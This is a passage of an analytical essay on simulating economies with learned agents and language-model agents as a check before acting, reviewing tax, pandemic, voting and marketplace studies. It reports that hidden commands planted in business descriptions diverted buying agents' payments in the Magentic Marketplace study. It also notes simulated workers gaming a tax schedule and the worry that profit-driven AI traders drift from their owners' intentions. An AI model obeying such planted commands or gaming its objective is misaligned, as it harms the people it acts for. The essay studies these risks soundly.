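The Saez formula can't predict this harm because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. The harm reaches people through prices, like the damage to solder shops in the tin example. Trade can also spread benefits. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) found that the builder gathered more of its own materials under the Saez tax and bought more from poorer workers under the learned tax. In the 2022 version, the least skilled workers earned 9% more from trading under the learned tax.

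### Workers who learn to avoid tax

The simulated workers also learned to game the tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins a worker earns in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. One who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 50. If the rates were swapped, the first worker would pay 20 and the second 50, so uneven earnings would increase the tax. This is probably why Zheng and colleagues did not see this behavior under the US federal rates, which rise with income.

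The learned tax lost more revenue to gaming than the alternatives did but still collected the most overall.

The workers can only find loopholes that exist in the simulation. The program gives them no way to hide income, move abroad or lobby for a lower rate, so training them for longer would not reveal how a tax might drive people out of a country.

### Does retraining answer the Lucas critique?

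Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers adapt to the planner's policy. This is partly right, since Lucas objected that people's habits may change when a policy changes.

The workers' preferences and abilities, including the cost of effort, their building skill and *η*, stay the same. The researchers chose these values so that the income distribution under US federal tax rates would roughly match the real one in 2018. As with the spending shares in the Austrian model, different values could fit the same data but imply different responses to a new tax, and retraining the workers cannot show which values are right.

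### Slightly different workers

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, show how much these assumptions can matter. They took taxes learned with one kind of worker and tried them on others who had a different *η* or behaved more randomly. These are some of the scores for equality × productivity:

| Tax | Original workers (*η* = 0.23) | *η* = 0.11 | *η* = 0.19 | *η* = 0.27 | 10 times the noise setting | 100 times the noise setting |
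|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Trained for the worst case | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

The AI Economist in this table learned its tax with the original workers. When *η* was 0.27 instead of 0.23, its score was 35% below the Saez formula's and 24% below the score with no tax. This change in *η* makes an extra coin worth about 22% less to a worker who has 500. Probably no one could measure a whole population's preferences precisely enough to rule out an error of that size.

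In the other columns, the same tax came within 3% of the best score in the table. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learned taxes generally do badly with unfamiliar workers, and some of their other results support this more strongly. A tax learned with extremely noisy workers scored only 104 with the original workers, less than a third of what the original workers achieved without taxes.

A learned tax could also fail on familiar workers. A tax that the planner learned with *η* = 0.27 workers scored 137 when the researchers tested it on the same kind of workers, who did better with no tax. The training itself must have gone wrong. Someone who looked only at the learned tax might not have noticed, so it is worth comparing any learned policy with simple alternatives, including doing nothing.

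To make the taxes more robust, Zhao and colleagues trained the planner against workers who partly try to make it fail. They explain the idea with a small game, adapted here as a choice between two taxes. Under tax A, the planner scores 100 if workers choose their best response, but 50 if they choose a response that leaves them 1% worse off. Under tax B, the planner scores 99 either way. Ordinary training favours A, although B is safer if people sometimes make small mistakes or want slightly different things.

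In the full simulation, each worker learns to increase

[*λ* × own utility − planner's score] / (1 + *λ*)

The program adjusts *λ* to control how much of their own utility the workers give up to hurt the planner. The worst plausible response is in general too hard to compute exactly, so this method approximates it.

The resulting tax scored a third higher than the ordinary learned tax with *η* = 0.27 workers, and only 3% lower with the original ones. That is a good trade for a pre-action check, which is meant for finding harm. But Zhao and colleagues overstate the result in saying that the new tax came within a standard error of the best score for every type of worker. With *η* = 0.27, it scored 164, give or take 9, while the Saez formula scored 189. The method also protects only against unexpected behaviour, not against errors in the simulated world, such as a missing market.

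### A version for the pandemic

The tax simulation has little connection to real data beyond the rough match with US incomes. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to Covid in the United States, using a simulation fitted to real data. The agents are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each of which decides how strict to make its restrictions. The planner is the federal government, which can pay people up to $55 a day. These payments reduce the economic damage from restrictions, which gives states a reason to be stricter.

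The researchers calibrated the simulation on data from 2020 and tested it on early 2021. Given the restrictions that states actually imposed, it captured 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. This is a reasonable out-of-sample forecast for such a simple model, but it does not test the model's predictions under different restrictions.

The learned policies were stricter than the real ones at the start of the pandemic and then relaxed faster. In the simulation, this led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal welfare, a weighted combination of health and economic output, was 4.7% higher than under the real policies. The planner paid out only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality, which saved the federal government money but left the states with less. Only 33 of the 51 states were better off, which the federal score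 alone would not have shown.

The result also depends heavily on how much weight the federal government gives to health relative to the economy, which is a value judgement that better data could not settle. When the researchers quadrupled that weight, the planner's payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion.

Trott and colleagues kept the policies simple enough for people to read. The learned rules sensibly tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as more people got vaccinated. They also relaxed restrictions simply because time had passed. The researchers point out that a policymaker might want to remove that part, which would have been harder to spot in a large neural network.

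To test whether errors in the simulation mattered, Trott and colleagues made infections and unemployment respond more or less strongly to restrictions, and the learned policies usually kept their advantage. But the simulation leaves out some important effects. Infections never cross state lines, so a state that reopens early cannot harm its neighbours. Restrictions work equally well however long they last, although people get tired of them. The simulation also does not distinguish between people within a state, so it cannot show whether a policy hurts one group more than another. Trott and colleagues write that they do not endorse using these policies in practice, and Zheng and colleagues say the same about their tax policies.

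### Real people in place of simulated workers

The 2020 working paper on the AI Economist includes an experiment with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Groups of four played a version of the building game for five minutes under each of four tax systems. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their coins and effort.

With human players, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez formula on equality × productivity and clearly better than no tax. It scored higher than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players. The researchers didn't retrain it on human players, but they divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

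This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers used one fixed set of tax rates, which they had picked from several learned policies that did well in simulation. The full AI Economist changes its rates from year to year, and that version achieved the 16% advantage over the Saez formula in the 2020 simulations. The screen also showed players how many more houses would be worth building that year, which probably made them behave more like the simulated workers.

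More seriously, the researchers switched off trading in the experiment because they could not design a trading screen that people found usable. In the simulation, a tax on the top earner reduces the poorest workers' incomes through trade, so the experiment could not show whether this side effect also occurs among real people.

The researchers also left out 14 of the 125 games because the players had together earned fewer than 1,000 coins. They had good reasons, since some players had lost their connection or never moved. But a tax that made people give up would also lead to low earnings, so this filter would remove some of the evidence of that effect. Excluding players only for technical faults would have been safer.

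Unlike the simulated workers, some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this was partly because players could not trade and so had less to gain from one another. The simulated workers could have used their houses as walls too, but they never learned to because it was not worthwhile.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

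The AI company DeepMind instead trained its planner on simulated players that imitate people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a game in which four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then determines each player's share. One player always gets 10 coins a round, and the other three get the same amount as one another, between 2 and 10.

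If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so they earn more by keeping their coins and taking a share of what others put in. If everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in, everyone gains by contributing, but the rich player stays far ahead. A third rule, which the researchers call liberal egalitarian, pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the three others have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6, and each player receives 6.4. The rich player loses 3.6 coins, and in the experiments rich players did contribute less under this rule when the others were poor.

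Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the choices of people who had played earlier versions of the game. Then they trained a planner to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
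|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Everyone gets back 1.6 times their contribution | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule learned with self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees whom the researchers had trained | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when the players' incomes were most unequal.

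The vote against the rule learned with self-interested players matters most for the AI Economist, because its workers are also self-interested. When incomes were unequal, that rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the players the rule was meant to help. When incomes were equal, voters had no clear preference between the two rules. Self-interested agents may therefore stand in for people well enough in some situations, but this experiment suggests they are least reliable when incomes are unequal, which is when redistribution matters most.

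These votes are some of the best evidence that a policy learned in simulation can work on real people, because the researchers tried the policy on new players and compared it directly with alternatives. But Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can vote for a rule that harms a minority. They also say their results do not support "AI government", and that elected people should remain responsible for putting policies into practice.

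### From small games to large economies

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner in simulation to recommend which members of a group should be connected. In groups of 16 people playing for real money, 77.7% cooperated by the end, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections stayed fixed. The planner encouraged uncooperative players to start cooperating, whereas earlier strategies had isolated them.

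Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, again trained a planner on networks that imitate people, this time in a game where players can sustain a shared resource by giving back some of what they receive, so the method apparently works on more than one kind of problem. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, points out that when everyone had the same income, the planner in the 2022 voting experiments rewarded contributions more than was needed to get a fully informed, self-interested player to contribute. This presumably helped people learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile. A planner trained only on players who already knew the best strategy would gain nothing by offering the extra reward.

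Imitating a whole economy would be much harder. The 2022 study used about 4,000 sets of pilot data for a single ten-round game with four players. The imitations are also open to the Lucas critique, because they copy how people behaved under past rules. Koster and colleagues deal with this by trying each new rule on people, adding the results to their data and training again. That works for a game that costs a few pounds per player. With a national tax, each round of testing would require changing the law, and a bad version would harm the people who lived under it.

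Trying a tax in one town first would miss some of its side effects. If the town's builders bought less timber, the national price would hardly change. Once the whole country had the tax, the price could fall and timber workers could lose income, much like the gatherers in the simulation. Similarly, a company that tested its purchasing AI on small orders of tin would not see how large orders could affect the price.

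Learned agents also make paired runs harder. To see how people would adapt to a tin purchase, an operator would have to train the agents twice, once with the purchase and once without. Even with the same random seed, the two runs would soon diverge, so the operator would need to repeat them many times to separate the effect of the purchase from habits the agents learned by chance. Zheng and colleagues trained their agents ten times for each tax on the open map, with at most ten workers.

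Researchers still often work at this scale. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new kind of planner in the AI Economist with four workers on the original 25-by-25 grid. Other researchers use different simulators, such as *EconGym* (2025), which covers a wider range of economic tasks, or replace the workers with language models, as in *LLM Economist* (2025).

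## Economies populated by language models

DeepMind had to collect thousands of records of people playing one small game before its networks could imitate the players. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has already learned from a great deal of text about how people work, shop and worry about money. A modeller can describe a household to it in plain words, ask what that household would do this month, and put the answer into a simulation without gathering new data.

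Language-model agents are attractive for a pre-action check because they can respond to events nobody planned for. A simulated household with a fixed rule, such as spending 94% of its income, ignores any news the rule does not mention. A simulated household that learns by trial and error needs millions of practice steps and responds only to its score. A language model can read that the local solder shop may close and respond at once. Researchers have built whole economies of such agents since 2023 but have rarely tested whether the agents respond as real people would.

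### Two numbers a month

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulates 100 American households with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Each month, the program sends the model a paragraph addressed to each household. The one for Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York, lists what he will earn if he works, what he spent and paid in tax last month, how prices have moved, his savings and his bank's interest rate. The model returns the probability that Mills works this month and the share of his money that he spends, each as a number between 0 and 1.

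Ages and wages follow US statistics for 2018. The model's input includes the previous month's exchange, and every quarter the model writes a short reflection on the economy for later use. The rest of the economy is a handful of formulas, with no firms. Wages and prices rise by a random amount when households want more goods than exist, and fall when goods pile up.

When a language model ran the households, unemployment generally stayed between 2% and 12% over 20 simulated years, and inflation stayed within five percentage points of zero after the third year. Households that followed rules from two older models at times produced price swings of over 20%, and households trained like the workers in The AI Economist left about 46% of people out of work. Li and colleagues got their result without fine-tuning the language model, which is an advantage. But the comparison was uneven, because they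 took the older rules from more complex simulations and used them in an economy the rules were not designed for.

They also looked for two regularities that economists expect. One is Okun's law, that output falls when unemployment rises. The simulation reproduced it with a correlation of −0.92, but its accounting makes any other result almost impossible. Every worker produces the same amount, so if unemployment among 100 households rises from 4% to 6%, the number at work falls from 96 to 94 and output falls by 2.1%, regardless of how the households make decisions.

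The Phillips curve, on which wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high, is a better test. In this economy, fewer workers make fewer goods, and a shortage of goods pushes wages up, so the curve slopes the wrong way unless households also cut their spending. Households run by the language model did cut their spending, and the correlation between unemployment and wage growth was −0.62. With rules from older models, the curve sloped the wrong way.

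Most of this evidence shows only that the economy looks plausible. The closest thing to a historical test used the COVID-19 pandemic. Li and colleagues added a sentence to the household descriptions saying that the US government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Simulated unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, though the numbers did not match. But the mechanism was wrong, because people in this economy are out of work only when they turn work down, whereas in 2020 employers laid off millions of people. An operator also could not use the simulation to test a wage subsidy for employers, because there is no way to enter that policy.

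### Taxpayers with written opinions

*LLM Economist* uses language models for both sides of the tax problem from The AI Economist. A hundred workers choose how many hours a week to work, and a planner adjusts the tax rates by up to 20 percentage points at a time. All of them run on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The workers' skills follow a curve fitted to a 2023 US census survey. The curve matches real incomes closely, but it is the only part of the simulation that the researchers compared with real data.

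Much of the workers' behaviour is a numerical search in words. A typical message to a worker is that working less has lowered its utility, so it should work more. The search may find the best number of hours, but it reveals little about how people respond to tax.

Written characters make the workers more human. One worker is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, and the model judges whether this person would be satisfied with the current rates. If not, the worker loses utility, with the penalty set so that one wrong tax bracket halves it. The simulated entrepreneurs turn out to be sensitive to tax, but that sensitivity was already written into their description.

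The planner's taxes produced 93% more welfare than the US federal rates. A schedule based on the Saez formula, which the researchers found by searching around the planner's solution, produced 114% more. The paper's summary says that the planner improves on Saez, but the Saez schedule did better in both of the paper's main comparisons. The planner still came close enough to provide good evidence that a language model can find sensible policies inside a simulator. Whether those policies would suit real Americans depends on whether the simulated workers react to taxes as real taxpayers do, which nobody checked.

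### A town where money stops moving

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, gave their agents much more to do. They placed 100 agents in a copy of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents walk around, work shifts, buy food and start conversations, and those who own a business can set its prices and wages. The program accounts for every rupee, so the researchers could follow money from one holder to the next.

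In one experiment, business revenue was 4.6 times as high in runs with twelve times as many tourist arrivals, because 50% more businesses made sales and each of those earned about three times as much. Wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and owners changed the prices of 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus.

In another experiment, 20 agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, they still held 96.7% of the money. By two measures they had spent 3–4% of it, compared with 20–50% for human households in earlier studies. Some of this gap may arise because studies of people usually follow spending for months. This is the main comparison Regmi and colleagues made between their agents and people. Their map of Pokhara is real, but they did not compare the simulated revenue or wages with the town's actual figures.

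If a purchase of tin made canned food more expensive to produce, the price of a meal in this town would hardly ever change. Owners used the price-setting command only about 18 times out of roughly 28,000 commands in a run. Regmi and colleagues could not separate the agents' reluctance to change prices from the effect of how the menus were designed. They note that reminding owners that they can raise wages might restore the missing link, but they did not try it.

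The length of a run also changed the result. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75. Most studies of this kind stop after a week or two, which can be too short to show slow changes in an economy.

### A rebellion and a field experiment

*Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulations with published research, a harder standard than looking lifelike. One simulation covers the decline of China's Grand Canal under the Qing dynasty. Two thousand residents can change jobs, move or rebel, while language models playing officials and rebel leaders debate what to do. The rebellion rate was 0.54 in towns beside the canal and 0.24 elsewhere, or 125% higher beside the canal. The historical study used as a benchmark had found a difference of 117%.

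The match is less impressive than it looks. The rates varied so much that moving each by half its standard deviation would put the gap anywhere from about 57% to 243%. Rebellion also grew at almost the same pace in both kinds of town, so most of the gap existed from the start and did not come from the canal's gradual decay. The modellers had also made dissatisfied residents more likely to rebel and given canal towns more jobs that depended on transport, which built part of the result into the model. They report that unrest no longer rose steadily when they replaced the language model with fixed rules. This supports their design, although other rules might have done better.

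A second test used a field experiment in Indian villages after the government withdrew large banknotes in 2016. The original researchers had explained the policy either to everyone in a village or to a few people, and had varied whether the villagers knew who had been told. These are the effects of making that public:

| Outcome | A few told, real villages | A few told, Eco3S | Everyone told, real villages | Everyone told, Eco3S |
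|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about the policy | +103% | +774% | −63% | −65% |
| Knowledge of the policy | +5.6% | +38.5% | −3.2% | −1.0% |
| Quality of choices | +81% | +1.3% | −48% | −0.9% |

Eco3S got all six directions right, which is probably the best evidence in favour of language-model agents from any of these four systems. The pattern is not obvious, and a modeller writing fixed rules could easily have missed it. When everyone knows that a few people were told, others have a reason to ask them, but when everyone knows that everyone was told, asking means admitting that you did not understand.

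But most of the sizes are badly wrong. In the last row, villagers chose between an old 500-rupee note, which banks would still accept, and a voucher worth only 200 rupees. An operator relying on the simulation would have concluded that publicity hardly affected such choices, when in fact it affected them a great deal. On this evidence, the agents are better suited to suggesting how people might react than to enforcing a numerical limit on harm.

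Eco3S can also write a new simulation from a plain-language request. It runs the simulation, compares the results with the expected trends, adjusts the settings and repeats, usually up to ten times, until the trends look plausible. The method reproduced a price bubble and Schelling's segregation, both of which have well-known results. Using it for a pre-action check could be dangerous, because the adjustments might remove the unexpected result that the check is meant to find.

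Chen, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEconomist*, built a similar research assistant with a useful restriction. If the simulator lacks the variables needed to answer a question, the assistant must report this instead of inventing an experiment. Their main evaluation scored the quality of the assistant's research ideas, not the accuracy of the simulated economy.

### Why a lifelike answer is weak evidence

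These four systems face more demanding tests than many others. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 social simulations with language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgement, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some used a language model as the judge. Most used a single run. None included the analysis needed to identify which settings drove the results.

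Even comparisons with real data often measured the wrong thing. Several studies of social media checked whether simulated posts resembled real ones, although they were meant to show how users would react to one another. Similarly, a simulated can maker could explain a price increase convincingly and still make the increase five times too large.

A language model may also recall an event instead of simulating it. GPT-3.5 had been trained on text about the pandemic before Li and colleagues asked it how households would behave in one. The models in Eco3S may have been trained on accounts of the Grand Canal rebellions and the Indian field experiment. A modeller can reduce the problem by describing only what a household would see, such as a closed workplace and understaffed shops, without giving a date or naming the disease. Forecasting an event that happened after the model's training ended would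 be a more convincing test. A new kind of action has no history to recall, so a check may work less well on it than success at replaying famous events suggests.

Simulated people can also be too much alike. Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that language models exaggerate the stereotypes of a group instead of reproducing the variety within it. In one simulation they reviewed, agents followed the crowd on Reddit more strongly than people do. *LLM Economist* draws its characters' traits, such as age and occupation, from separate statistics, so it only roughly reproduces how those traits go together. In Eco3S, residents get two-word personalities such as "cautious and pragmatic", and the modellers chose the highest randomness setting they had tried to make decisions more diverse. But a household that answers at random differs from one that is consistently cautious, even if their monthly averages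 look the same.

Adding agents does not solve this. If each agent's error has variance *σ*² and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average error over *N* agents is

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

With 100 agents and independent errors, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one agent's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 71% of one agent's error, and even a million agents would barely reduce it. Too little variety among agents is especially harmful in simulating a run on a currency or a bank, where the outcome can depend on one person who waits slightly longer than the rest.

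The wording of prompts also affects the results. EconAgent's program tells a household it "became unemployed" if it did not work last month. Li and colleagues chose that phrase partly because it makes the model more inclined to accept work, so the simulated unemployment rate depends on it. In *LLM Economist*, the planner reached 84.9% of the best possible welfare in one test. It reached 77.9% without the sentence that encouraged it to try new taxes, and 63% without the sentence that told it to settle on the best tax so far. An operator could repeat each check with several phrasings, but would still have to decide what to do if the results disagreed.

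Replacing the underlying model can change the economy more than anything else. When Regmi and colleagues switched from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b, the agents' median wealth fell by 23% and the share of agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking rose by 62%. All nine pairs of runs shifted in the same direction on each measure. For any one measure, the chance of this would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%, if the two models behaved alike. Part of the difference may be technical, since gpt-oss-20b's economic commands failed about twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six pairs of runs, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

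Other studies found the same sensitivity to the choice of model. *Shachi* (2025) reran EconAgent with several models and got different economic behaviour from each. In Eco3S, four of five models gave similar results, and the fifth produced more rebellion and an inconsistent trend. If an operator validates a simulator with one model and the supplier then replaces that model, the validation no longer applies.

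Language models, like learned agents, also make paired runs less precise. Wei and colleagues can save a simulation and restart it with and without an intervention, but the models may answer the same question differently each time. The runs must therefore be repeated, and each repeat takes far more computation than in a simulation with simple rules.

### When the traders really are AI systems

These are all failures to imitate people. But if a language model makes the decisions in the real market, a simulator can use the same model with the same instructions, and it should reproduce the model's quirks. Even the lack of variety may be realistic, because if a hundred companies hand their purchasing to the same product, their mistakes will be correlated.

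The simulated town in Nepal can also be read this way. Regmi and colleagues wanted to know what might happen if AI agents took on economic roles. If such agents really controlled a town's shops and its residents' money, the simulation's unspent windfalls and unchanging prices would be a warning rather than a failure of realism.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The Microsoft simulation has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for, say, a restaurant with certain dishes and live music, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays. Its score is the order's value to the customer minus the price, and an order that doesn't meet every requirement has no value. If the dishes cost $10 on average and the researchers value the right order at twice that, a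 $9 order that meets every requirement scores 20 − 9 = 11, while a $7 order from a restaurant without live music scores 0 − 7 = −7.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. When agents had to search for themselves, they did worse. Most of the commercial models still beat a simple strategy of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

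When searches returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60–100% of the time and rarely taking the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although the smallest was 4.5 times. A purchasing AI with this bias would buy its tin from the dealer with the fastest software. A small dealer with cheaper tin but a slower system could go out of business, and nobody could have predicted this from records of human buyers.

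Some agents were also easy to deceive. The researchers let businesses add fake awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often diverted all the payments from GPT-4o and two smaller models. A check that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would miss this danger in a market where many firms used the other models.

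These experiments used invented customers and businesses, and no agent learned from earlier trades. In a real market, businesses would soon discover that acting quickly is profitable, and developers might correct the habit. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator would have to repeat the tests with current ones. The operator would have more trouble finding out which models the other traders use and what instructions they have. Those traders' owners have good reason to keep this secret, since anyone who can copy a rival's agent can practise exploiting it.

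### Traders that people cannot understand

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, considers what could happen as AI agents spread through financial markets. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, as when a tin dealer knows how much metal is in the warehouse and the buyer does not. Both still know what a full warehouse would mean for the price. Brunnermeier describes a deeper problem, asymmetric understanding, in which an AI acts on a picture of the world that people cannot translate into their own concepts, while the AI can learn how people think and respond. Prices would then be harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage in dealing with the market.

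Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative worst case and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers. The proposed precautions include keeping some markets separate so that people can fall back on them, giving central banks simpler rules, and running stress tests that account for which AI systems are active in a market.

If Brunnermeier is right, simulators built from past human behaviour have a more serious problem than the one Lucas described, that people would change their habits under a new policy. An economist can at least try to work out what those people would want. If AI agents replace them, the records describe traders who have left the market, and imagining oneself in the AI agents' position may not help an economist work out what they want. A language model that convincingly imitates a human tin dealer would also simulate the wrong kind of trader.

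But you can predict an agent without understanding it. An operator with a copy of a dealer's AI can put it in a simulated market, raise the price of tin and see what it does. Bansal and colleagues discovered the preference for first offers this way, without knowing what inside the models caused it. Brunnermeier's argument is therefore a stronger objection to simulators that describe traders with human rules than to those that run the traders' actual software.

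Running a copy still shows only how the agent behaves in the situations tested. An agent that finds a rare way to exploit other traders may do nothing unusual in a thousand ordinary runs. The copy also becomes outdated if the real agent keeps learning. Brunnermeier expects that agents trained to maximise a fixed goal, such as trading profit, are the most likely to depart from their owners' intentions. The operator would also need to simulate how these agents learn, and the result might depend on chance events early in training.

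For years to come, most markets will probably include both people and AI agents, and each will adapt to the other. A solder shop owner who discovers that AI buyers take the first offer may buy faster software or decide to sell only to people. Neither records from before the AI arrived nor tests of a copy of the AI on its own would show which the owner chooses.

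## A language model that tests policies in a simulator before choosing

A language model can also choose the policy. Mi and colleagues had a language model set national taxes or pension rules, and let it try each candidate in a simulator before deciding. This case comes closest of all to a pre-action check, because the simulated result determines what the AI does.

The language model found taxes that raised simulated GDP by about 9–10%. But Mi and colleagues measured this gain in the same simulator that the model had used to choose the taxes, and a search for the plan with the best simulated results tends to select one whose benefits the simulator overestimates.

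### Households copied from a survey

The simulator combines simulated households, modeled on survey data, with equations for the rest of the economy. The data come from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same households several times. The team trained neural networks on pairs of interviews from 2014 to 2018, using 32,401 pairs for spending and 14,607 for working hours. From a household's earlier answers and some of the changes in its circumstances since then, the networks predict how much its spending or hours have changed. They are trained to match both each household's change and the spread of changes within groups of similar age and income.

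The other part is EconGym, a kit of 11 types of household, firm, bank and government that a modeller can combine. In the version that Mi and colleagues describe, a single firm represents all producers, and its output is

*Y* = *Z* × *K*<sup>*α*</sup> × *L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

where *K* is capital such as machinery, *L* is labour, *Z* is productivity and *α* determines how much capital matters relative to labour. One bank takes deposits and lends, and a government taxes, spends and borrows. The economy has only one kind of good, so it could not represent a shortage of tin.

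To set the remaining parameters, the team started the economy in 2014, ran it with about 500 combinations of values, and kept the combination that best matched national data for 2015–2019. They then measured how much it had reduced the error compared with their starting values:

| Where they measured the error | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The three random runs used in the search, 2015–2019 | 45.1% |
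| Five new random runs, 2015–2019 | 33.0% |
| Five new random runs, 2020–2025 | 16.8% |

The search had selected values partly because they suited the chance events in its three runs. About a quarter of the improvement disappeared with new chance events, and half of the remainder disappeared in later years. A language model that searches for policies in this simulator faces the same problem.

### Right about the crowd, wrong about the household

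In the test years, 2020–2024, the distributions of simulated and real household spending overlapped by 94.9%. The overlap was 78.0% for working hours, partly because too few simulated people were out of work. In the survey, 24.1% of people reported zero hours, while the network predicted zero or less for about 7%.

The overlap for spending is high largely because each prediction starts from what the household spent at the earlier interview. A network that predicted no change for any household would probably produce a similar distribution.

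The network is much worse at predicting changes, which a policy check depends on. Its error is 0.88 for changes in spending and 0.94 for changes in hours, on a scale where predicting the average change for everyone scores about 1. Squared, these errors imply that the network explains about 22% of the variation in spending changes and 11% in hours changes. Some of the rest is noise in people's answers, which no model could predict.

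The predicted distribution of spending changes nevertheless overlapped with the real one by 90.9%. Suppose one household cuts its spending by $1,000 and another raises it by $1,000. A network that swaps the two still predicts the distribution exactly, despite being wrong about both households. This hardly matters for a forecast of total spending, but it matters a great deal for a check meant to show who gets hurt. Among households whose income had fallen, the network's median predicted cut in spending was also more than twice the real one.

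In *EconGym*'s own realism test, simulated distributions moved closer to those in a 2022 survey of household finances as the number of simulated households grew. But the households in its experiments had learned their behaviour from that same survey, so the test is closer to calibration than validation. It would be more useful to test how the simulated households respond to a change in policy. *HouseholdBench* (2026) includes questions about such responses, but it tests language models rather than networks like *EconGym*'s. The models did equally well on data from after their training ended, which suggests they were not just recalling the answers.

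Mi and colleagues also simulated the whole economy from 2014 to 2025 without giving the simulator new data. From 2020 to 2024, the simulator's typical error for the level of output was about 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for their benchmark, a life-cycle model that Mark Gertler published in 1999. The two were about equally accurate on annual growth. Gertler built his model to study government debt and social security, so it is probably a weaker benchmark than the autoregression that the Austrian model struggled to beat.

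The simulation missed the contraction of 2020, as any economic model without data on the pandemic would have. When the team cut everyone's hours by 8% for that year, output fell by 3.3% and then grew by 5.2% in 2021, close to the real 6.1%. Consumption grew by only 3.1%, well below the real 8.5%.

### Two models disagree about debt

Mi and colleagues then tested a policy that the United States never followed. The government borrows early, raising its debt from 101% of GDP in 2014 to 180% in 2018, and then brings it down to 121% by 2024. In the comparison run, debt rises slowly to the same 121%. These are the short-run effects of borrowing early:

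| | Economic World Model | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.684% | +0.242% |
| Total investment | −2.193% | −1.948% |
| Productive capital | no change | −1.475% |
| Output | +0.098% | −0.489% |

In both models, people consume more and total investment falls. In Gertler's model, this leaves firms with less machinery, so they produce less. In the Economic World Model, the whole fall in investment comes from inventories, so firms keep their machinery and output rises slightly.

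No data can show which model is right about output, but the disagreement is still useful to an operator. A language model searching the Economic World Model for ways to raise GDP would count early borrowing as a small gain, but in Gertler's model the same borrowing causes a loss five times as large.

### Policies for GDP, welfare and pensions

Mi and colleagues ran the planning experiment with a version of DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese language model. In one condition the model chose policies directly, and in the other it proposed candidates, simulated each one and picked a policy based on the results. The table shows how much using the simulator changed the final-year outcome, averaged over five pairs of runs.

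| Goal and policy | Effect on the goal | Effect on hours worked | Effect on GDP |
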